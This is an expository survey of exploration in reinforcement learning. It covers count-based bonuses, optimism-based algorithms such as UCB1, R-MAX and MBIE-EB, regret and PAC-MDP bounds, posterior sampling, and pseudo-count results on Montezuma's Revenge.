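# Exploration and intrinsic motivation in deep reinforcement learning

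## What exploration is, and why random actions are not enough

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward that scores the result, and adjusts its behavior to collect as much reward as it can. Exploration means trying actions whose results the agent does not yet know well. It matters because the agent cannot learn from rewards it never finds. Deep reinforcement learning, which stores what the agent has learned in a neural network, reached human-level scores on many Atari video games by 2015, but hardly scored at all on a few games where rewards are rare. Much of the research on exploration grew out of those failures. In one large family of methods, the agent's own learning system computes an extra reward for encountering something new or surprising.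 This is called intrinsic motivation, a term from psychology.

### States, actions and values

The usual formal description of the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of environment states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a function r that gives the reward for each transition. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as one game played until the last life is lost.

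An agent starts in cell A of a corridor with three cells, A, B and C. It can step left or right, and a step left from A leaves it in A. Entering C gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and all other steps give 0. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment on, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every further step of delay: R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state. With γ = 0.9, the values are 1 for B and 0.9 for A if the agent always steps right. If it instead picks left or right with equal probability, it takes longer on average to reach C, and the values drop to about 0.79 for B and 0.65 for A.

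An action-value function q(s, a) gives the expected return for taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. For the policy that always steps right, q(A, right) is 0.9 and q(A, left) is 0.81. An agent that knows these values only needs to compare them to choose the better action.

There are two broad ways to learn them. A model-based agent estimates the transition rule and the reward function and uses them to plan. Once it knows that "right" leads from A to B and from B to C, it can work out the values without moving. A model-free agent corrects its values or its policy directly from experience. The deep Q-network (DQN), the system behind the Atari results of 2015, is model-free. After each step it moves its estimate of q(s, a) towards the reward just received plus γ times the highest estimated value in the next state. In the corridor, the first arrival in C raises the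 estimate for stepping right in B. The next time the agent steps right from A, the estimate for that step rises too, because the highest estimate in B has risen. Value spreads backwards from the reward in this way, so the process cannot start until the agent has received its first reward.

### Exploring by chance

An agent exploits when it takes the action that looks best on its current estimates, and explores when it takes another action to find out whether those estimates are wrong. Exploring means giving up whatever reward the best-known action would have brought. The simplest compromise is the ε-greedy rule, under which the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value with probability 1 − ε and a uniformly random action with probability ε. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) observed in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* that most practical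 systems still relied on rules this simple, although methods that count visits to each state had much better guarantees.

Agents that learn a policy directly usually get their randomness from an entropy term. Entropy, −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions. It is zero when the policy always picks the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. Designers add a small multiple of it to what the agent maximises, so that the policy becomes less random only where that earns enough extra reward. Bellemare and colleagues noted that A3C, a widely used method of this type, needs such a term to produce any sensible results.

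This is good enough for some problems, such as multi-armed bandits, where each round consists of a single choice, as at a row of slot machines. Regret is the total reward lost by learning compared with acting optimally from the start. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), ε-greedy guarantees that regret in a bandit grows with the number of rounds T as T^(2/3). It therefore still learns, but more slowly than the best methods, whose regret grows as √T.

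### The combination lock

The situation is different when the reward depends on a whole sequence of decisions. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* illustrates this with a "combination lock", a chain of states with two actions in each. The good action moves the agent to the next state, the bad action ends the episode, and the agent receives a reward only for the last good action.

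Suppose the lock has 20 choices. An agent that has never seen a reward has no reason to prefer either action. If it breaks ties at random, ε-greedy picks each action with probability 1/2 at every step, and so does a policy with an entropy term. The chance of 20 correct choices in a row is (1/2)^20, so the agent succeeds about once in 1,048,576 episodes. With 30 choices, it succeeds about once in 1.07 billion episodes.

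Assuming that the agent picks actions by coin flip is fairly optimistic. A neural network starts with arbitrary values, and if these favour the wrong action at every step, an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 picks the right one only one time in twenty. The chance of opening the lock is then about 10⁻²⁶ per episode. Even after learning the whole combination, an agent that still acts at random a tenth of the time opens the lock in only 36% of its episodes.

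Now suppose the agent remembers which action ended the episode at each position and does not repeat it. It guesses wrong at half the positions on average, and each wrong guess ends an episode, so it opens the lock after about 11 episodes and never needs more than 21. To test the next position, it must first repeat the choices it has already settled, which teaches it nothing new. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) uses the term deep exploration for this kind of behaviour, in which the agent considers both what an action will reveal immediately and what it will allow the agent to learn later. Random variation of single actions, which researchers call dithering, does not take later learning into account.

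DeepSea, a grid version of the lock, is still a standard test. *Delightful Exploration* (2026) repeats the result that the number of episodes ε-greedy needs grows at least as fast as 2^H, where H is the depth of the grid. *EUBRL* (2025) gives a similar warning about Boltzmann exploration, in which the agent favours actions with higher estimated values but gives every action some chance.

How much the lock tells us about real tasks is less clear. The lock is best read as a worst case, because exactly one sequence in a million opens it, whereas in most games many different sequences of joystick movements lead to the same place. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017), which works through the same chain, nevertheless calls it very representative of problems with sparse rewards and compares it with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge.

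### Sparse rewards, deceptive rewards and rewards for curiosity

The reward in the lock is sparse, meaning that almost nothing the agent does at first will produce it. A deceptive reward is worse, because it trains the agent to go the wrong way. *Variational Deep Q Network* (2017) tests agents on a row of states in which the far right end gives a reward of 1, the left end gives 1/1000, and the agent starts right beside the left end. Once the agent has stepped left and received the small reward, going left has a positive estimated value, while the estimate for going right is still zero. An ε-greedy agent then steps right only when it happens to pick that action at random. With ε = 0.1 this happens one time in twenty, so the agent explores less well than it would if the small reward were not there.

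Researchers call a task a hard-exploration problem when its rewards are so rare or so misleading that random variation of actions almost never finds them. Atari games include both kinds. In Pitfall! and Tennis, random play is more likely to bring penalties than points, and Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) reported in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that many simpler agents therefore learn to stay put.

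One response is to add a reward for exploring. The extrinsic reward e comes from the task, such as the game score. The agent's own learning system computes the intrinsic reward i, or bonus, usually for novelty or surprise, and the agent learns from the sum r = e + i. A simple bonus for reaching a state shrinks as the number of earlier visits to it grows. An agent in the lock would then be rewarded for reaching positions it has rarely visited, long before it receives any extrinsic reward.

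The psychological ideas behind intrinsic motivation date from the mid-twentieth century. Daniel Berlyne studied curiosity as a drive aroused by novelty, surprise and complexity. Robert White argued in 1959 that hunger and other bodily needs could not explain why animals and children explore and play, and that they do so to become competent in dealing with their surroundings. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan later built a theory of human motivation around the difference between doing something because it is interesting and doing it for a separate outcome. The computational version is much simpler. Bellemare and colleagues summarise its guidance as "explore what surprises you", and the learning algorithm maximises intrinsic reward as it would any other reward.

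### Montezuma's Revenge

The standard test of exploration is Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game from 1984. The player moves an explorer through the rooms of an Aztec pyramid, jumping, climbing ladders and chains, and avoiding skulls, snakes, laser gates and floors that disappear. In the Atari 2600 version, the first level has 24 rooms. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that the rewards are hundreds of steps apart even under optimal play. Many wrong moves along the way are fatal.

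The level also has a deceptive reward. It contains four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but each key works only once. To finish the level, the agent must enter a room behind two locked doors, so it has to save two keys and leave two easier doors shut, even though opening them would give an immediate reward. An agent that takes every reward as soon as it can will not have enough keys left to finish.

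Programs used to be able to avoid such difficulties in Atari games. The original console had no randomness, so the same sequence of actions always produced the same result, and a program could search for a good sequence, memorise it and ignore the screen. Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with a program they named the Brute, which averaged 6,909 points in the game Asterix against 3,501 for DQN. To prevent this, they used sticky actions. At each time step, the emulator has a fixed chance, which they set at 0.25, of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. With sticky actions, the Brute's average fell to 308, while DQN's fell only to 3,123.

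If each change of action has a 25% chance of being delayed, a memorised route with 20 changes gets through without a delay about three times in a thousand (0.75^20), but an agent that reacts to what it sees can correct for a delay. Scores on Montezuma's Revenge with and without random delays are therefore hard to compare, and Burda and colleagues note that several systems that learned the game from expert demonstrations were run without the delays.

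Early deep agents failed even without such a rule. Bellemare and colleagues reported in 2016 that most published agents averaged close to zero on Montezuma's Revenge and never saw most of the 24 rooms. The likely reason is the same as in the lock example. Until a reward arrives, DQN has nothing to propagate back to earlier states, so the action it rates best depends on the network's initial weights. The random actions that ε-greedy mixes in rarely get the agent safely across even one room. Discounting adds to the difficulty, because with γ = 0.99 a reward 300 steps away is weighted at about 5% of its full value.

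But this explanation is incomplete. According to Burda and colleagues, an agent that acts at random picks up the first room's key about once in every few hundred thousand steps, and gets out of that room about once in every few million. They conclude that the early failures were not necessarily failures of exploration. Atari agents are usually trained for 200 million frames, about 38 days of play. An agent that chooses a new action every four frames makes 50 million choices in that time, enough for a random player to pick up the key a hundred times or more.

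So DQN had rewards to learn from but mostly did not learn from them. The training curves from Machado and colleagues fit this reading, because their DQN agents occasionally found rewards but never came to collect them consistently. The researchers attribute this at least partly to the enormous number of samples a network needs before it can represent the game usefully, a need that is hardest to meet when rewards are so rare.

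Several agents with better learning algorithms but no special exploration method reliably reached about 2,500 points in Montezuma's Revenge. In the comparison by Burda and colleagues, PPO, a standard policy-learning algorithm, averaged 2,497 when trained on the game score alone, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. DeepMind (2020) wrote that all earlier deep agents had "consistently failed to score" in four games, including this one. That was true of the first DQN agents but not of the agents of 2018, some of which had used exploration bonuses to score well above 2,500.

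An agent can score low on Montezuma's Revenge because it never found the reward, or because it found the reward but failed to learn how to get back to it. The number of rooms the agent reached is better evidence of how well it explored than its score is, and Bellemare's and Burda's groups both reported the two together.

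## Optimism under uncertainty and what can be proved

The agent that remembered its failed choices in the combination lock followed a simple form of optimism in the face of uncertainty. Under this principle, an agent acts as if whatever it does not know well is as good as its experience still allows. It then either collects a high reward or soon discovers its mistake and corrects its estimate.

### Upper confidence bounds

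Suppose two slot machines, A and B, pay either 0 or 1. An agent plays each once, and A pays 1 while B pays 0. If the agent then always plays the machine with the higher average, it will stay with A forever, because A's average can never fall to B's average of 0. It will do so even if B pays 1 nine times in ten and A only one time in ten.

*Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) analysed a rule called UCB1 that prevents this. UCB1 gives each machine a score, x + √(2 ln t / n), where x is the machine's average payment so far, n is how often the agent has played it, and t is the number of rounds so far. The agent plays the machine with the highest score.

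Say that after 100 rounds, A has paid 54 times in 90 plays and B has paid 5 times in 10, for averages of 0.60 and 0.50. The added term is 0.32 for A and 0.96 for B, so the scores are 0.92 and 1.46 and the agent plays B. If B keeps paying half the time, the agent plays it for about 44 rounds in a row before its score drops below A's.

The added term comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent payments between 0 and 1, the probability that the true mean exceeds the observed average by more than w is at most e^(−2nw²). With w = √(2 ln t / n), this bound is 1/t⁴, or one in a hundred million at t = 100. A machine's true mean is therefore almost never higher than its score, and the agent keeps playing a poor machine only while it has little data on it.

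Cesa-Bianchi gives the resulting limit on regret in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*. With K machines and a gap Δ between the best mean and the next best, the regret after T rounds is at most (8K/Δ) ln T + 5K. For two machines and a gap of 0.1, the limit is about 2,220 after a million rounds, while always playing the worse machine would give a regret of 100,000. Regret grows only logarithmically for any fixed gap, and the √T rate in the previous section holds for the least favorable gap.

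### Optimism over many steps

When the reward depends on a sequence of decisions, the agent also has to reach the states it is uncertain about. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) solved this with an algorithm called E3 (Explicit Explore or Exploit). In an unfamiliar state, the agent takes the action it has tried least often there. Once it has tried every action in a state often enough to trust its estimates, it counts the state as known. It models only the known states, plus one extra state that stands for all the others.

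Whenever the agent arrives in a known state, it uses this model to compute one plan for earning reward without leaving the known states and another for escaping them. It follows the earning plan if that comes close to the best possible return, and the escape plan otherwise. Kearns and Singh proved that one of the two always works. If no policy that stays in the known states comes within α of the best return over the next T steps, the best policy must earn part of its return elsewhere. Some policy therefore leaves the known states with probability at least α/G, where G is the largest return possible in T steps. Each escape adds to the agent's data on an unfamiliar state, so the number of escapes it needs is limited.

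*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) needs only one plan at a time, the best one for the agent's current model, so the agent never has to decide whether to explore. In the initial model, every action in every state gives the maximum reward and leads to an imaginary state that keeps giving it. After trying an action in a state m times, the agent replaces this imaginary outcome with what it has observed. The plan either leads the agent through actions it has tried fewer than m times, so that it learns something, or stays among well-tested actions, in which case the plan's estimated return is accurate and close to optimal.

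On the 20-choice lock, m = 1 is enough because the lock is deterministic. At the first position, the agent's model gives both actions the highest possible value, so the agent picks one arbitrarily. If it picks the bad action, the episode ends and the agent records that the action gives no reward. If it picks the good one, it moves to the second position, where the same is true of both actions. In later episodes, it takes the good action at every position where it has tried both, because its model assigns an imaginary reward to the next untried action.

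Every failed episode eliminates one wrong action, so the agent fails exactly 20 times. These failures take 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 steps. With 30 choices, the agent fails 30 times and takes 465 steps. The ten extra choices roughly double the number of steps for R-MAX but multiply it by 1,024 for an agent that flips coins. The R-MAX agent tries every wrong action even if it opens the lock on its first attempt, because it values an untried action above a reward of 1.

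In an environment with randomness, the agent has to try each action many times. Brafman and Tennenholtz's proof requires the number of tries, m, to be at least (4NTR/ε)³, where N is the number of states, T the planning horizon, R the maximum reward and ε the error they accept in the average reward. With 20 states, a horizon of 20 steps, a maximum reward of 1 and an ε of 0.01, that is about 4 × 10¹⁵ tries of each action. A polynomial bound can thus still be very large, and anyone who uses R-MAX has to choose a much lower m, which the proof doesn't cover. Rao and Whiteson also report that R-MAX performs poorly in practice, which they attribute to its random choices in each state before it has reliable estimates there.

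Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, made the optimism gradual. Their algorithm MBIE-EB computes its action values from the equation

Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′) + β / √n(s, a)

where R̂ and T̂ are the rewards and transition probabilities estimated from data, the sum runs over next states s′, the maximum is over actions a′, and n(s, a) counts how often the agent has taken action a in state s. Without the last term, this is the ordinary equation for optimal action values. The bonus falls to β/2 after four tries and to β/10 after a hundred. Because the values of later states include their own bonuses, a rarely tried action at the end of the lock also raises the value of every step towards it. MBIE-EB can drop a clearly bad action early, whereas R-MAX considers it perfect until the m-th try.

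### The PAC-MDP guarantee

E3, R-MAX and MBIE-EB all have "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantees. Strehl and Littman use a version that Sham Kakade introduced in 2003. It compares V^A(s_t), the algorithm's expected return from its state at step t, with V*(s_t), the optimal return from that state. The sample complexity of exploration is the number of steps at which V^A(s_t) < V*(s_t) − ε. An algorithm is PAC-MDP if, for every ε and δ, this number and the computation per step both stay below some polynomial in the number of states S, the number of actions A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ), with probability at least 1 − δ.

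The bound for both MBIE-EB and R-MAX is S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶), up to logarithmic factors. The number of steps a slightly modified R-MAX needs grows only linearly with S.

The definition does not restrict when the bad steps occur, because an agent may reach part of its environment very late and will then make mistakes there. It also compares the agent only with the best it can still do from its current state. An agent that has fallen into a pit it cannot leave counts as near-optimal from then on, so the guarantee does not protect against irreversible mistakes.

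These bounds are also a poor guide to choosing an algorithm. Strehl and Littman note that the bound for Delayed Q-learning, a model-free method, grows more slowly with S and A than any earlier bound, but they report that MBIE and MBIE-EB collect far more reward in practice.

### How fast a bonus may shrink

The bonus in MBIE-EB shrinks as 1/√n, the same rate as the typical error of an average of n observations. Kolter and Ng (2009) proved in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time* that a bonus that shrinks faster cannot give a PAC-MDP guarantee. For every bonus of at most β/n^p with p > 1/2, there is an environment in which the agent, with probability above 0.15, stays worse than optimal by a fixed amount for an unlimited number of steps.

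The proof uses two slot machines. One always pays a known amount, say 0.50, and the other pays 0 or 1 at random with a slightly higher mean, say 0.55. Suppose the agent has played the random machine 100 times. In about one case in ten, the machine's average payout is 0.48 or lower. A bonus of 1/n then raises the estimate to at most 0.49, and the agent switches to the fixed machine. Playing the fixed machine gives no new information about the random one, so the agent never switches back. A bonus of 1/√n would add 0.10 and keep the agent playing the random machine.

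Kolter and Ng nevertheless recommend a bonus of β/(1 + n), because they measure their algorithm against an optimal Bayesian agent. Such an agent starts with a belief about which environments are likely, updates it after every observation, and maximises the reward it expects over the next H steps. It explores only if the information is likely to increase its reward within those H steps. Computing its policy exactly is impossible for all but very restricted problems, because the agent would have to plan over every belief it might come to hold. With the β/(1 + n) bonus, Kolter and Ng's algorithm comes within ε of the Bayesian agent's expected reward on all but about SAH⁶/ε² steps. For the PAC-MDP algorithms, which aim for the true optimum, the corresponding number is about S²AH⁶/ε³.

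An agent with 50 rounds left at the two machines could expect to gain at most 2.5 payments by going back to the random one, so giving up on it is reasonable. Over a million rounds, the same decision would lose it 50,000 payments. The PAC-MDP standard therefore suits an agent that will use its knowledge for a long time, and the Bayesian standard suits one with a short horizon and a trustworthy prior. Bellemare and colleagues later used the result to argue against curiosity bonuses proportional to immediate information gain, which also shrink too fast to meet the PAC-MDP guarantee.

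### Regret bounds

An agent can satisfy the PAC-MDP definition while losing a little reward on every step forever. Regret counts these losses too. For an unbroken run of T steps, regret equals Tρ* minus the total reward collected, where ρ* is the highest average reward per step that any policy can reach. If regret grows more slowly than T, the agent's average reward approaches ρ*.

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the UCRL2 algorithm. It keeps confidence intervals for all rewards and transition probabilities, picks the environment within them that allows the highest average reward, and follows the best policy for that environment until it has doubled its data on some state and action. Its regret bound depends on the diameter D, which is the average number of steps the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another,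 for the pair of states where this takes longest. The 20-choice lock, with a restart after every failure, has a diameter of 19. If the good action worked only half the time and otherwise ended the episode, the diameter would be about a million, and no exploration method could reach the last position quickly on average.

Azar, Osband and Munos studied episodes of a fixed length H in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Their algorithm, UCBVI, adds a bonus to the estimated rewards before each episode and plans backwards from the last step. Its regret grows with √S, whereas that of Jaksch and colleagues' UCRL2 grows with S. UCRL2 bounds the error in all the next-state probabilities, but the agent needs only the expected value of the next state, a single number that takes less data to estimate. A bonus based on the variance of the next state's value removes another factor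 of √H.

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. T is the total number of steps.

| Algorithm | Setting | Regret | Lower bound for any algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | one unbroken run, average reward, diameter D | DS√(AT) | √(DSAT) |
| UCBVI, variance-based bonus | episodes of H steps, same transition rule at every step | √(HSAT) | √(HSAT) |
| UCBVI, variance-based bonus | episodes of H steps, a separate transition rule for each step | H√(SAT) | H√(SAT) |
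| UCBVI-γ | one unbroken run, discounted reward | √(SAT) / (1 − γ)^1.5 | √(SAT) / (1 − γ)^1.5 |

*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) presents matching upper and lower bounds on regret for the case where each step of an episode has its own transition rule. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs* (2020) proves nearly matching bounds for discounted rewards.

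The gap for UCRL2 took longer to close. Tossou, Basu and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities*, claim a regret of √(DSAT) for a variant with variance-based intervals. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024) credits another algorithm from 2019 with optimal regret, but notes that nobody can run it efficiently. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning*, reproduced a lower bound similar to that of Jaksch and colleagues, but found that the published proof of another well-known lower bound did not hold.

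A regret bound also limits how long an agent needs to reach a low average regret. Dividing the UCRL2 bound by T gives an average regret per step of DS√(A/T), which falls below ε once T exceeds D²S²A/ε². *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (2019) makes the same conversion, but replaces D with the maximum expected cost of getting from one state to another.

A matching bound can still be of little use on a small problem. The √(HSAT) bound for UCBVI holds only once T exceeds H³S³A. On the 20-choice lock that is 128 million steps, or 6.4 million episodes, by which time an agent choosing at random would have opened the lock about six times. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proved an optimal bound without a minimum T, for a related algorithm. *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI* (2025) continues the work on UCBVI itself.

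### Acting on a sampled belief

The agent can instead draw one possible world at random from its beliefs and act as if it were true. In 1933, William Thompson proposed this method for choosing between two medical treatments, and it is now called Thompson sampling. In the earlier example, A had paid 54 times in 90 plays and B 5 times in 10. If the agent started out considering every payout rate equally likely, it now believes that A's rate is 0.60 give or take 0.05, and B's is 0.50 give or take 0.14. It draws one rate for each machine and plays the machine with the higher draw. It would choose B about a quarter of the time, whereas UCB1 would play B 44 times in a row.

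Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) extends this to whole environments. At the start of each episode, the agent samples one complete set of transition probabilities and rewards from its beliefs, computes the best policy for it, and follows that policy until the episode ends. In the lock, if the sampled environment has a large reward for an untried action in position 12, the agent makes the 11 known choices to get there. If it sampled a new environment at every step, its goal would keep changing and it might never reach position 12.

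Malcolm Strens proposed the method in 2000. Ian Osband, Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy proved in 2013 that its regret is at most of order HS√(AT), up to logarithmic factors, when averaged over environments drawn from the agent's prior. This guarantee is weaker than the bounds in the table, which hold for every environment. In their experiments, however, PSRL lost much less reward than UCRL2, probably because UCRL2 makes optimistic assumptions about every state and action at once, and these are far less likely to all be true together than any one is alone.

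A deep network has no explicit posterior distribution to sample from. Bootstrapped DQN, which Osband, Van Roy and two colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2016, substitutes an ensemble of ten output heads on one network, each with its own estimates of the action values. The heads start from different random weights, and each can train on its own random part of the data. The agent picks one head at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end.

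On the row of states from the previous section, which has a small reward near the start and a large one at the far end, Bootstrapped DQN learned to reach the large reward on long rows where ordinary DQN failed. A version that picked a new head at every step did much worse, which suggests that staying with one head matters as much as having heads that disagree. On Atari, the method learned many games faster than DQN but made almost no progress in Montezuma's Revenge.

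The ensemble has a weakness when rewards are rare. If the agent has seen only rewards of zero, every head learns to predict zero, and the heads may then agree even about states the agent has never visited. Osband, John Aslanides and Albin Cassirer addressed this in 2018 with randomised prior functions. They paired each head with a second network whose random weights stay fixed, and added the two outputs to get the prediction. Training adjusts only the head, which learns to cancel the random network's output wherever there is data. Elsewhere the random outputs still differ, so some of the combined predictions are high and lead the agent to explore those states. Bootstrapped DQN solved much deeper versions of DeepSea with this addition than without it.

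### Exploring before the reward is known

Chi Jin, Akshay Krishnamurthy, Max Simchowitz and Tiancheng Yu asked in 2020 how much an agent must explore if it learns what the task is only afterwards. In their setting, called reward-free exploration, the agent first collects data without any reward. It then receives a reward function and must use only that data to compute a policy within ε of the best one. The data must be good enough for any reward function.

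The algorithm goes through the states one at a time. For each state, it runs an ordinary learning algorithm rewarded only for reaching that state, and saves the resulting policies. It then collects data by following randomly chosen saved policies. States that no policy reaches with meaningful probability do not matter, since they can add almost nothing to any return.

The number of episodes grows as S²A/ε², times a power of H, and provably no algorithm can avoid the S². With a known reward, SA is enough. The extra factor of S arises because, without a known reward, the agent needs reliable estimates of the probabilities of all possible next states, rather than just the expected value of the next state.

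### Why the bounds do not carry over to pixels

All these bounds grow with the number of states, and the lower bounds show that this is unavoidable if every state may behave differently. Kearns and Singh said in 2002 that they had not dealt with environments so large that the agent has to generalise between states. Atari agents usually see the screen as 84 × 84 pixels in 256 shades of grey, and the number of possible images has almost 17,000 digits. Any one game produces only a tiny fraction of them, but Bellemare and colleagues point out that agents in such domains rarely see exactly the same state twice. MBIE-EB would therefore give nearly every screen the same bonus, so the bonus would not help the agent choose where to go.

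A neural network can generalise between similar screens, but this is not enough in the worst case. For example, a game might consist of 20 left-or-right choices, where every sequence leads to its own final state and exactly one final state gives a reward. Unlike the lock, this game gives no sign of a wrong choice until the end. Even an agent that knows this structure and never repeats a sequence has to try about half of the 1,048,576 sequences on average.

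Stronger assumptions also don't guarantee that an agent can learn from a manageable number of samples. Gellért Weisz, Philip Amortila and Csaba Szepesvári studied environments in which the optimal action values are a weighted sum of d known features, so the agent only has to find d weights. They proved in 2021 that some of these environments still require a number of samples that grows exponentially with d or the horizon, whichever is smaller.

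Efficient exploration becomes possible again if the environment has a suitable structure. In a linear MDP, the rewards and transition probabilities, not just the optimal values, are linear in d known features. Jin, Zhuoran Yang, Zhaoran Wang and Michael Jordan proved a regret bound of order √(d³H³T) for this case, regardless of the number of states. Their bonus is large when the current features differ from those the agent has seen before. If each state-action pair has its own feature, it reduces to the count-based bonus β/√(n + 1). But someone has to supply the features and know that the environment is linear in them. A deep agent learns its features from the data it collects while exploring, so nobody can check whether the assumption holds before the agent has explored.

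## Novelty measured by counting

Exact counts don't help an agent that sees a game as pixels, because almost every frame has a count of zero or one. A useful count must also rise when the agent sees a similar frame, which requires a definition of similarity.

### A count derived from a probability

Bellemare and colleagues took their counts from a density model, a program that assigns a probability to every possible frame and adjusts these probabilities after each frame it receives. Let ρ be the probability of a frame before the agent sees it, and ρ′ the probability of the same frame after one more sight of it. In a simple tally, ρ would be the number of earlier sightings divided by the total number of frames, and one more sighting would add 1 to both numbers. Bellemare and colleagues required the same of any density model and treated the two numbers as unknowns:

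ρ = N̂ / n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1)

Substituting N̂ = ρn̂ into the second equation gives n̂ = (1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ), and therefore

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If a model's probability for a frame rises from 0.02 to 0.03 after the model sees it once more, the pseudo-count N̂ is 0.02 × 0.97 / 0.01 = 1.94, and the total pseudo-count n̂ is 97. If the probability rises only from 0.02 to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196. The model initially gave both frames the same probability, but it had much less left to learn about the second.

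Any particular Atari frame has a tiny probability, so its pseudo-count depends almost entirely on the ratio of ρ′ to ρ. A frame whose probability rises by half has a pseudo-count of about 2, and one whose probability rises by 1% has a pseudo-count of about 100.

If the density model simply counts observations, the pseudo-count equals the true count. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) calculates the pseudo-count for a model with four possible observations that each start with a count of one, and gets the true count plus one. The formula fails if a frame becomes less probable after the model trains on it, because the pseudo-count is then negative.

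For Atari, Bellemare and colleagues used a simple model called CTS. It shrinks the screen to 42 × 42 pixels in eight shades of grey, predicts each pixel from up to four neighbours above it and to its left, and multiplies the pixel probabilities. So a frame the agent has never seen can have a high pseudo-count if all its small patches were common in earlier frames.

They checked the result in Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. Their test policy kept the chicken still for 250,000 frames, moved it up for the next 250,000, and then repeated both phases. They tracked the pseudo-counts for the chicken's starting position and for its arrival at the top of the screen. By the end, the chicken had been at the start about 140,000 times and had reached the top 1,285 times.

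The pseudo-count for the top was almost zero on the first arrival, grew roughly in line with the real count, and always stayed below the pseudo-count for the start. It also rose slightly while the chicken stood still at the bottom, because the two scenes share most of their pixels. Both pseudo-counts were a fraction of the real counts, and the ratio between them didn't match the ratio between the real counts. The test therefore supports using pseudo-counts to rank frames by familiarity, but not to estimate how many times the agent has seen a frame.

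### Counting and information gain

Many earlier curiosity methods rewarded information gain, which is how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs. In this case the beliefs are weights on a set of candidate density models, and information gain is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the new weights and the old ones. It is usually too expensive to compute. Prediction gain, log ρ′ − log ρ, needs only the two probabilities. Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for a weighted mixture of models that never lower the probability of a frame they have just seen,

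information gain ≤ prediction gain ≤ 1/N̂, and prediction gain ≤ 1/√N̂

In the first example above, the prediction gain is log 1.5, or 0.41, while 1/N̂ is 0.52 and 1/√N̂ is 0.72. At a pseudo-count of 100, prediction gain is at most 0.01, but a bonus of 1/√N̂ is still 0.1.

The theorem guarantees that a bonus of 1/√N̂ is never smaller than the information gain, but the bonus can be large even when the agent has learned little. The information gain also concerns which frames appear, not what the agent's actions do. Bellemare and colleagues call counting and intrinsic motivation "two sides of the same coin", a stronger claim than the inequality supports. The PAC-MDP guarantee of MBIE-EB applies only where pseudo-counts equal true counts, and they had no proof of this for games played from pixels.

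"Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation" compares three bonuses on 60 Atari games using the A3C algorithm: prediction gain, 1/√N̂ and 1/N̂, where N̂ is a state's pseudo-count. Prediction gain did best early, but after 200 million frames 1/√N̂ was ahead of both prediction gain and A3C with no bonus. The 1/N̂ bonus did poorly, perhaps because it drops too abruptly.

### Fifteen rooms of Montezuma's Revenge

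For their main experiment, Bellemare and colleagues added this bonus to the game score:

bonus = 0.05 / √(N̂ + 0.01)

A completely new frame earns a bonus of 0.5, a frame with a pseudo-count of 1 earns 0.05, and a frame with a pseudo-count of 100 earns 0.005. Atari agents usually cap each game reward at 1, so a new frame is worth about half as much as picking up a key.

The agent learned with Double DQN, a version of DQN less prone to overestimating values. Bellemare and colleagues also mixed its usual one-step target with the Monte Carlo return, the discounted sum of the rewards the agent received over the rest of the episode.

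After 50 million frames of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with the bonus had visited 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, compared with two for the agent without it. The bonus agent averaged 2,461 points at that stage and 3,439 after 100 million frames, more than any agent had previously scored. One of its five runs consistently reached 6,600 points.

The bonus alone, without the Monte Carlo return, still made the agent explore much more than one with no bonus, but its value estimates soon deteriorated and its score fell. In *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*, Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) later tested agents with both the bonus and the Monte Carlo return, with only one of them, and with neither. On the hardest games with sparse rewards, neither brought any significant benefit alone, but together they led to rapid progress.

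A likely reason is that the bonus fades while the agent is still learning from it. One-step updates pass a reward back to earlier states gradually, and by the time the value has spread 100 steps back, the frame that earned the bonus may no longer be new. The Monte Carlo return credits all 100 steps at once. But it can also lower performance because it includes the consequences of the agent's own mistakes. Ostrovski and colleagues found that it reduced scores in Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout.

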